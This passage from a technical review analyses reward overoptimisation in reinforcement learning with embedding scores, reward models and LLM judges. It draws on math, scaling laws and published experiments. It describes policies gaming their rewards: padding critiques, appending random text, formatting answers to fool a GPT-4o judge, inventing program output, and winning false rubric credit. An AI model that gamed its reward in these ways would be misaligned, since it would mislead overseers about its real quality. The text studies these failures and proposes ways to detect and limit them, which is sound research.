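Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals p_L. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, the better-scoring one is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other under p_L when L = 20.

Now let u(y) be the true quality of answer y. A small increase in L changes the logarithm of each answer's probability at the rate r(y) − E_L[r], where E_L is the average under the current policy. Answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Average quality therefore changes at the rate

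dE_L[u]/dL = Σ u(y) p_L(y) (r(y) − E_L[r]) = E_L[ur] − E_L[u] E_L[r] = Cov_L(u, r)

The covariance is positive if answers with above-average scores tend to have above-average quality. Replacing u with r turns the covariance into the variance of the score, which is never negative, so the average score never falls as L grows, even if average quality falls.

The covariance depends only on the answers that the current policy writes, weighted by their probabilities. A scorer can give an answer a badly wrong score without doing harm as long as the policy almost never writes that answer. But optimisation changes the probabilities, so an error that didn't matter at the start can matter later.

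Suppose the policy gives three kinds of answer to the question about the blue sky. A correct paraphrase of the teacher's sentence has a quality of 1 and a cosine of 0.80. A remark about reflections from the sea has a quality of 0 and a cosine of 0.50. A near-copy of the teacher's sentence with "absorb" in place of "scatter" has a quality of 0 and a cosine of 0.95. It is an exploit, an answer that scores high without being good, but the starting model writes it only once in a thousand attempts. Since only the paraphrase has any quality, its probability equals the average quality:

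| L | Paraphrase (= average quality) | Sea answer | Near-copy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The scorer's errors stay the same throughout, but at first the policy mostly chooses between the paraphrase and the sea answer, which the scorer ranks correctly. By L = 20 the sea answer has almost disappeared, and the policy is left choosing between the paraphrase and the near-copy, which the scorer ranks wrongly. The covariance here equals the paraphrase's probability times (0.80 − average score), so quality peaks at 0.92 when the average score reaches 0.80, at L ≈ 16.

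The penalties used in practice allow much stronger optimisation than this. Su and colleagues used a β of 0.01, which corresponds to L = 100, and at that value the near-copy would have almost all the probability. GRPO can strengthen optimisation further, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies the reward's weight by 20 while the penalty stays the same. Real runs usually stop long before they reach the best policy for their penalty, so the number of training steps often limits optimisation more than β does.

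Strong optimisation also makes the policy sensitive to tiny errors. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this sensitivity when several answers are almost equally good. Without regularisation, the best policy picks only the top-scoring answer, so a small change in one score can switch it to a completely different answer. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness removes these jumps but makes the policy more random. The KL penalty has a similar effect, which weakens as L grows. If an answer's score moves from 0.001 below a rival's to 0.001 above, the odds between them change by a factor of 1.04 at L = 20, but by a factor of 55 at L = 2,000. Near-ties are common among embedding scores because cosine similarities cluster closely.

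### Measured overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human ratings were too expensive, they treated the score of a reward model with six billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

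True quality rose and then fell, as in the three-answer example. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in quality:

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at distance d = exp(a/b − 1), where a and b depend on the scorer, and falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. Best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In its formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

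Larger scorers had a smaller b, so quality took longer to decline. More training data also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked in quality at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early. It didn't improve the true quality at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it agrees with the calculation above, where β changes how far the policy moves along the curve but not the curve's shape.

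Part of the shortfall needs no exploit at all. If the score equals quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. The share of any increase in the score that is real is then

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

so half of it is real if the two variances are equal. This kind of error slows improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data, for which the link between score and quality weakens.

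*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate scorer. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the win rates but did not prevent the decline, so long answers were not the only cause.

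Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the set-up with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model represented true quality, and the scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers asked how much optimisation a scorer can support if it learned from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the qualities of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

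σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 24%.

The measured peaks followed the predicted growth in proportion to the square root of log M, plus a constant. The square root fitted clearly better than a curve in log M for the two larger scorers, but only slightly better for the smallest. The trend remained when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting model and either kept the best-scoring ones or reweighted the answers by the exponential formula. They did not train any policies, so their results exclude errors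 on answers that only a trained policy would produce.

A pretrained encoder used without further training has not been trained on quality comparisons, so this law doesn't show how far a policy can safely be optimized against its scores. The law is more relevant to scorers trained on ratings, such as PrefBERT.

### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

The covariance is the product of three quantities:

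Cov(u, r) = ρ · σ_u · σ_r

where ρ is the correlation between quality and score and the σs are their standard deviations. A score can therefore rank answers well and still teach slowly if it barely separates them. If the paraphrase and the sea answer differ by 0.30, raising the odds between them from 1:4 to 4:1 takes L ≈ 9. If they differ by 0.03, it takes L ≈ 92.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, for language models trained by policy gradient, the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the score to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this lower bound tenfold, even if the scorer ranks every pair of answers correctly.

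The researchers tested this on a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, again using a strong reward model to represent true quality. One scorer squeezed the true rewards closer together without changing their order, so it still ranked every pair of answers correctly. After the researchers put all scorers on a common scale, this scorer's rewards had a variance of 0.111. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but their rewards had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate scorer than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, an imperfect scorer even did better than the unsqueezed true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. Over longer training, quality levelled off sooner with imperfect scorers and could decline.

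After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the score and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative. These figures don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only a handful of scorers, one of which was built to have high accuracy and low variance.

The policies learned with RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. Dividing by the spread, as GRPO does, would cancel out a uniform shrinking of the scores, but it would also magnify the scorer's errors.

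The best scorer also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models, and none of the four gave the best results for every policy. One reward model had the largest score variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it ranked answers too inaccurately for true quality to improve as much. A scorer that separates a weak model's answers may give almost identical scores to everything a stronger model writes.

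### Rare answers with very large errors

In the three-answer example, a stricter KL penalty would have kept the policy near its best point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. The policy can then raise its average score without limit by very occasionally writing an answer that the scorer vastly overrates. This barely increases the KL penalty, because almost all of the policy's answers stay the same.

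For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The policy raises the chance of such an answer to 1/t, which adds about 1 or more to the average score:

| Size of error, t | Original chance | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

The more extreme a score's errors are, the less a policy has to diverge from the starting model to raise its average score by the same amount. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to 0 as desired. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues don't show that training would find such policies, and they think other outcomes are more likely under an ordinary KL penalty.

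If the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose the scorer makes large errors only on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Strong selection for high scores will then find overrated mediocre answers, because they are more common than excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

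They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a normal distribution. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Writing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, so they can't rule out worse cases.

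Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the result on heavy tails doesn't apply to it directly. If a score stays within a range of width w, a policy can change its average by at most

w √(KL/2)

which follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With scores between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.013 can raise the average by no more than 0.08. The rescaled cosines of Pappone and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues are bounded as well. A plain dot product has a limit only if the embeddings have limited length. GRPO adds its own cap, since the advantage of one answer in a group of G can't exceed √(G − 1), or about 2.6 for a group of eight.

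Because the score is bounded, a policy can't make unlimited gains for almost no KL penalty, but it can still overoptimise. In the sky example, all the scores lie between 0.50 and 0.95, yet quality falls to 0.33. A bounded score can also behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. If a policy's cosines have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.02, an exploit at 0.97 is six standard deviations above the mean. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well. Whether this is true of the cosines for a given encoder and policy has to be tested, and measurements on conventional reward models don't settle it.

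### Random and systematic errors

For a checker that gives only 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form. If the policy answers correctly with probability p,

Cov(u, r) = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Quality rises as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

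Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition from a model of GRPO's updates, writing J for TPR − FPR. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and noise only affects how long this takes. If J is negative, wrong answers take over, and if it is 0, the policy drifts. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also requires the starting model to produce a correct answer occasionally.

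Random errors are harmless in the long run because every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. A checker that accepts 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones gives average rewards of 0.6 and 0.2, in the same order as the true rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues use this kind of noise model to correct the training signal, and they estimate the rate of false negatives during training. Their two corrections improved results with both artificial and real checker errors.

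A frozen encoder gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are not random in this sense. The policy can learn to produce text that triggers these errors, and J then changes during training. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift, in which case the sign of J gives only the current direction of learning.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker's systematic errors affect training. They trained two models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added a known fault to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers that used a certain mathematical notation had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid that notation.

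Accepting wrong answers kept accuracy below the level reached with a perfect checker. A checker that accepted any answer within a certain relative error of the right one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost all attempts earned the same reward. An embedding score has a similar weakness, since it gives near misses almost full marks. Unlike the binary checker, it could still separate good answers from near misses if the encoder represents them differently.

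Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept any answer that contained a given word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output, giving −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. The covariance explains the difference. Adding "Certainly" doesn't make an answer worse, and once every answer contains it, the rewards have no variance and learning stops. Answers containing "python" used a worse method to solve the problem, so the reward favoured worse answers.

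The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer led to collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides led to a plateau, even though it made more errors.

### Checks before training

These results suggest some checks on an embedding scorer that need only a set of prompts, answers sampled from the policy that will be trained, and people to grade some of those answers.

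To check a scorer, designers can have people grade perhaps 8 to 16 answers to each of 50 prompts, then count how often the scorer orders two answers to the same prompt as the graders do. Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for likelihood scores. The count should compare answers only within a prompt, as GRPO does. Suppose two answers to an easy question have cosines of 0.90 and 0.88 and grades of 4 and 5, while two answers to a hard question have cosines of 0.60 and 0.58 and grades of 1 and 2. The correlation between cosine and grade over all four answers is 0.93, yet the scorer orders both pairs wrongly. The average covariance between score and grade within prompts is more informative than the count because it estimates how fast quality will change at the start of training.

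To find out whether the spread in scores reflects more than wording, the designers can reword some answers without changing their meaning and measure how much the cosines change. If rewording typically shifts a cosine by 0.01 and different answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.012, most of the spread comes from wording. A better encoder or shorter answers would then help more than rescaling the scores.

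Agreement between the scores and human grades among the highest-scoring answers best predicts what happens later, because training shifts the policy towards those answers. The program can score a thousand answers per prompt, and people need to grade only the top 20 or so. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so choosing from a larger sample approximates a policy that has moved further. In the sky example, a small sample would make the scorer look excellent, because the highest-scoring of 16 answers is the paraphrase about 96% of the time. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 is the near-copy about 63% of the time.

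If people also grade a random sample of answers, the designers can predict the whole curve of average grade against L by weighting each answer by exp(L · r) and recalculating the average as L increases. The prediction becomes unreliable once a few answers carry most of the weight. It also misses any exploit that isn't in the sample. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, and some exploits are far rarer than that at the start.

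A scorer that fails these checks is unlikely to train a good policy, but passing them only shows that the scorer works on answers like the starting model's. EPIC distance has the same limitation because it depends on a chosen sample of steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The designers therefore need to repeat the grading on answers from saved copies of the policy during training. If the best-scoring answers to a prompt start to get lower grades than the rest, the covariance has probably turned negative, and further training on that score will make the policy worse.

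## How policies exploit the scorer, and what limits it

The near-copy that says "absorb" is a made-up example, but policies have found real exploits. The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts exploits by their target. A policy can inflate surface features such as length, take shortcuts that look like sound work, exploit a judge's biases, or tamper with the tests and cameras that supply the scorer's input. For written answers scored by an encoder, surface features are the main concern. Few published cases involve embedding scores, and most of the detailed evidence concerns LLM judges.

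### Exploits observed with embedding scores

The clearest case for text appears in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), which describes a policy trained on GSM8K maths problems with two rewards, one for the correct final answer and one for variety among its responses. The policy learned to add random text after the correct answer, which made its responses more varied. To try to prevent this, the researchers multiplied the variety reward by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. The policy still added random text, but the text was now superficially related to the prompt. A comparison with a reference answer would have been stricter, because a reference contains specific claims and a prompt usually doesn't.

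Wieting and colleagues saw repetitive translations in early trials, and the robot arm of Fu and colleagues stopped beside a door it had not opened. Both are also examples of a policy exploiting its scorer.

Language mixing is a less certain case of exploitation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language check, the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. But that run also used BLEU, and they report no run with the embedding score alone. The policy may also have mixed the languages from the start and continued because nothing discouraged it, rather than learning to mix them for a higher score.

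Optimisation can raise an image's CLIP score without producing what the text describes. *FASTER* (2026) presents an image-editing method and tests it on a request for sunglasses. Optimising CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text, raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different guidance term produced visible sunglasses but scored lower, at 0.271. The method edits individual images and doesn't train a policy, so the example shows only that optimisation can find high-scoring images that don't match the text.

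*FewStepRL* (2026) reports training runs in which CLIPScore was an image generator's only reward. CLIPScore rose, but a separate aesthetic score fell by 0.64 to 0.98 and the accuracy of text in the images fell by 0.18 to 0.19. This failure is milder than the missing sunglasses, since the images may have matched their prompts better while getting worse in ways that CLIPScore hardly measures.

### Exploits that remain predictions

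Mean pooling lets a policy raise its score by repeating relevant sentences. Suppose an answer has two sentences of equal length, a relevant one with the embedding (1, 0), the same as the reference, and an irrelevant one with the embedding (0, 1). Their average has a cosine of 0.71 with the reference. If the policy writes the relevant sentence three times, the average becomes (0.75, 0.25) and the cosine rises to 0.95, although the answer contains nothing new.

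Wang and colleagues, who trained base models to match reference answers, added a penalty for repetition. An answer received −1 if its longest repeated passage exceeded both 100 characters and 10% of the reference's length. They call the penalty a precaution and report that training was stable without it. This is only mild evidence that repetition is not a problem, because a stable run can still produce some.

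The policy could write up to 4,096 tokens, but the small encoder processed only the first 512, so anything the policy added after that would not have changed its similarity score. The paper describes the encoder's limit as sufficient for most outputs and does not report that the policy exploited this.

A policy could also raise its cosine by copying the reference's style, such as its usual opening or its level of formality. Researchers have tested for this with a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, by rephrasing a policy's responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that 43% of that policy's gain in reward vanished. Designers could test an embedding reward the same way, by rewording answers from before and after training and measuring how much of the gain in cosine remains. If most of it disappears,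 the policy has probably learned the references' style more than their content.

Some exploits involve inputs unlike the scorer's training data. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an image generator that was supposed to draw a given number of animals instead wrote text in the picture, and the vision-language scorer rated the picture as showing the right number. A CLIP reward might have the same weakness, because the captioned photographs used to train CLIP often contain writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes stories with stray non-English tokens in the middle of sentences, written by a model trained on self-verified rewards. A few such tokens would barely change a long story's average embedding, so a cosine reward might not penalize them. It would also give the model little incentive to add them unless the encoder overrated them.

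### Better-documented cases with other scorers

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained models to compare two answers, write critiques and choose the better answer. Part of the reward was the similarity between the model's critiques and a person's, which a language model measured by matching their arguments. The first measure of similarity was recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. The policy learned to write an excessive number of critiques. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

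On a fixed test of 49 labelled examples, recall had the highest accuracy of all the measures tried, at 93.9% with the strongest scorer. The test didn't reveal that recall has no penalty for extra critiques, because the examples came from models that weren't rewarded for adding them.

Switching to F1, which also penalizes critiques that match nothing, helped for a while. After longer training, the policy repeated the same critiques, its similarity reward rose unreasonably, and its choices became less accurate. The researchers then instructed the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

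BERTScore's recall would also be vulnerable to padding, since extra words can only add possible matches, apart from their effect on neighbouring words' embeddings. The cosine between whole answers gives some protection, because irrelevant additions pull the answer's average embedding away from the reference, but much less against additions on the same subject.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes similar padding in a model that names the emotions in a video. The word-matching reward ignored synonyms, so a longer list of emotion words had a better chance of containing the right ones at no cost. The researchers tried three length penalties that multiply the reward. For a reference of three words and an answer of six, the multipliers are

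1/(6 − 3 + 1) = 0.25, 3/6 = 0.50 and log 3/log 6 ≈ 0.61

Such penalties suit lists of labels, where the reference's length is a reasonable guide to how long an answer should be. For explanations, they would also lower the reward for a student's answer that is correct but fuller than the teacher's.

Formatting can mislead an LLM judge even when the judge has the right answer to compare with. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained on factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, began to rise around step 400 and went from about 5% to about 95%. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labelled as context.

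On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the trained model's answers correct, well below the peak of the training curve. Only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference answer, no improvement on the 8.0% before training. Of the answers marked correct, 85% lacked the reference answer. Word matching can miss valid paraphrases, but they can't plausibly account for so large a difference.

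Su then had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers without changing their content. This raised the untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA from 5.3% to 17.3%. The bias was consistent, since five repeated rounds of judging gave nearly the same results. But the exploit appeared in only one of 16 training runs, and it did not recur after Su switched to a shorter judging prompt.

Adding headings and bullet points is the exploit least likely to carry over to a reward based on cosine similarity. They change the meaning of a text very little, and they should raise its similarity to the references only if the references use them too.

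### Rubric rewards and the spread of false credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation throughout training. A seven-billion-parameter policy answered medical and science questions, and a verifier checked each answer against a weighted list of criteria. The paper compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies judged the same answers but did not influence training.

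Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three outside judges rejected:

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

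Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria. The 39% and 65% figures cover only newly credited criteria, many of them borderline, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10.3%. But this difference can't explain the rise from 39% to 65%, which shows that a growing share of what the policy learned was worthless.

The most common error, at 32.9%, was marking a multi-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts. Another 21.1% came from checking that an answer was on the right topic without checking its precise claim. Embedding scores should have both problems, because an answer that gives only one of two required causes can still have a high cosine similarity, and ordinary contrastive training encourages matching by topic.

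Even the strong verifier did not guarantee better answers. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges who did not use it preferred the starting model. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of desirable content, so longer answers with more claims could meet more criteria. Similarity to a reference answer also does not directly penalize false additions, although a reference answer is less open-ended than such a rubric.

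### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty and early stopping both make the policy less likely to reach rare, overrated answers, but they also limit real improvement. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), on image generation, notes that a KL penalty can slow gains in both the score and true quality, and that stopping early may leave the policy undertrained.

*MIRA* (2025) shows the trade-off with a deliberately crude reward for dark images. Stronger regularisation lowered the reward but kept the images closer to their prompts, as measured by CLIPScore. Stopping early would have had a similar effect. CLIPScore was used here to check quality, not as the optimisation target, so it could reveal harm that the reward did not measure.

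Early stopping requires a measure other than the reward. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training verifier's score peaked at or just before the end, so it gave no signal to stop early. With the weak verifier on medical questions, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its gain on that benchmark.

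They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates their average log-probability per token with and without the rubric:

gap = log-probability without rubric − log-probability with rubric

If the values are −0.9 and −0.7, the gap is −0.2. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. Within each run, it correlated with the outside judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. An equivalent for embedding rewards would be harder to build, because a policy with the reference in its prompt could copy it.

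### Rules against known exploits

A rule can remove the reward for an exploit that designers have anticipated. Zhang and colleagues check the script of each character to detect answers that mix languages. They call this check a hard constraint, but they add its 1 point to 1.5 times the rescaled similarity, so a mixed answer can still receive a higher reward than a pure one. With a threshold of 0.56, a pure Tibetan answer with a cosine of 0.60 receives 1 + 0.14 = 1.14, while a mixed answer with a cosine of 0.90 receives 1.16. Such a wide gap in cosine should be rare, which may be why the check worked well. Multiplying the similarity by the check would give every mixed answer a reward of 0.

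In the critique experiments, Wang and colleagues used a stricter rule that gave a model credit for similar critiques only if it also chose the right answer. When they removed this condition, average accuracy across their benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.8%, and the similarity reward stagnated or fell late in training. The method works only if a program can check some part of the answer.

Policies can also find new ways around rules. A policy can avoid a penalty for repeated passages by rewording them, and SCPO's rule against crediting the same step twice doesn't prevent it from crediting a useless step that resembles a new one. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which a program checked only whether a model's rule gave the right labels. Some models simply listed the labels, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks. An unnecessary rule can also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues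 added a reward for keeping translations to a certain length, the translations did not improve and the model's score for Chinese reading fell by about two points.

### Several scorers

If a reward averages several scorers, an exploit has to deceive more than one of them to pay well. This works best when they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry only about two effective votes. If the errors of every two scorers have the same correlation ρ, then averaging n scorers reduces noise as much as

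n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine scorers are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.44 ≈ 2.3. Several text encoders may be just as redundant, since many learned from similar pairs of texts and pool their tokens in similar ways. An encoder combined with a verifier that reads the answer and the reference together should have less error in common.

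When a reward combines several scorers, improving one score can also hold back the others. *FewStepRL* combined CLIPScore with HPSv2 and PickScore, two models that predict which images people prefer. CLIPScore had a standard deviation of only about 0.01 among images for the same prompt, so it had little influence on an equally weighted sum. When the researchers gave it eight times the weight of each of the others, the other two scores stopped improving. Averaging also lets a very high score from one model make up for a low score from another. Using the lowest score prevents this, but then a single scorer can discourage a good answer by mistakenly scoring it low.

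### Retraining the scorer

A frozen scorer becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the scorer was trained on. Wang and colleagues observed this with a model that predicted the critique reward where no human critique was available. The frozen version grew less accurate during training, while a version they kept updating on the policy's latest critiques stayed accurate. The updates could correct new errors because they relied on a set of examples with human critiques.

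Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to avoid needing new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally while processing an answer. These change as the policy learns, so the reward model can adapt. After every policy update, R2M retrains only the final scoring layer and the small component that reads the hidden states, which keeps the added computation small.

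For each prompt, it takes the answers with the highest and lowest scores and reduces the loss

−log σ(r_high − r_low)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This widens the gap between the two scores. Adding R2M to the RLOO algorithm raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points and the length-corrected win rate by 2.9 to 6.1 points.

The scorer supplies its own labels, so if it gives the near-copy with "absorb" the highest score and a correct paraphrase the lowest, the update will strengthen that error. R2M's second loss term spreads out the scores within a group, which could amplify meaningless differences among similar answers. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and a scorer that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

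Huang and colleagues tested R2M on learned reward models, not on cosine scores. A plain encoder has no scoring layer to retrain, but designers could grade the policy's latest high-scoring answers and use the bad ones as negatives in contrastive training, which would supply the near-misses that random negatives lack. The grading would have to continue, because the policy could find another exploit after each update.

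### A judge outside training

Evaluation by a separate judge can reveal exploitation, though it doesn't prevent it. Testing on new questions is not enough if the grader stays the same. In Su's case, the SimpleQA questions were absent from training, but GPT-4o graded both the training and test answers, so the exploit raised the test result along with the reward. A crude search for the reference answer immediately revealed the problem.

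The judge should also apply a different standard from the reward's. Three strong judges using the rubric still preferred the trained policy, and Mahmoud and colleagues discovered the loss of factual accuracy only when they dropped the rubric. A second encoder comparing answers with the same references would be a poor check on an embedding reward. It would be better to ask a person or a capable language model whether the explanation is correct.

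Outside judges still share some errors with the scorer and with one another, and using them often is expensive. If designers repeatedly choose the saved policy that an outside judge scores highest, they also begin to select for that judge's mistakes. People therefore need to grade some answers that played no part in choosing the policy.

### Whether a stronger scorer is enough

Rocamonde and colleagues provide the most hopeful evidence. Their simulated humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model, and that model's score alone was enough to teach it five of the eight postures. But the scorer may still have flaws that policies could exploit on other tasks.

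In the rubric experiments, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that stronger verification reduces exploitation without ending it. This may be slightly too pessimistic about the verifier itself. The error rate among newly credited criteria held steady at 15% to 21%. Exploitation should make that rate rise, so these errors could be ordinary mistakes on borderline cases.

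A judge's size alone does not reliably indicate how strong it is, however. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which meaningless symbols or stock opening phrases led judges to accept wrong answers, and larger judges were not consistently safer. The average false acceptance rate was 80.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 14.6% for GPT-4o. They also stress that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

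The two sets of experiments differ most in how fully the goal was specified. An image shows nearly everything that matters about kneeling, so a scorer that recognises the posture can judge nearly all of the goal. A rubric or reference answer covers only part of what makes an explanation good. If a student adds a claim about sunsets that the teacher never mentioned, even a perfect encoder can't establish whether that claim is true.
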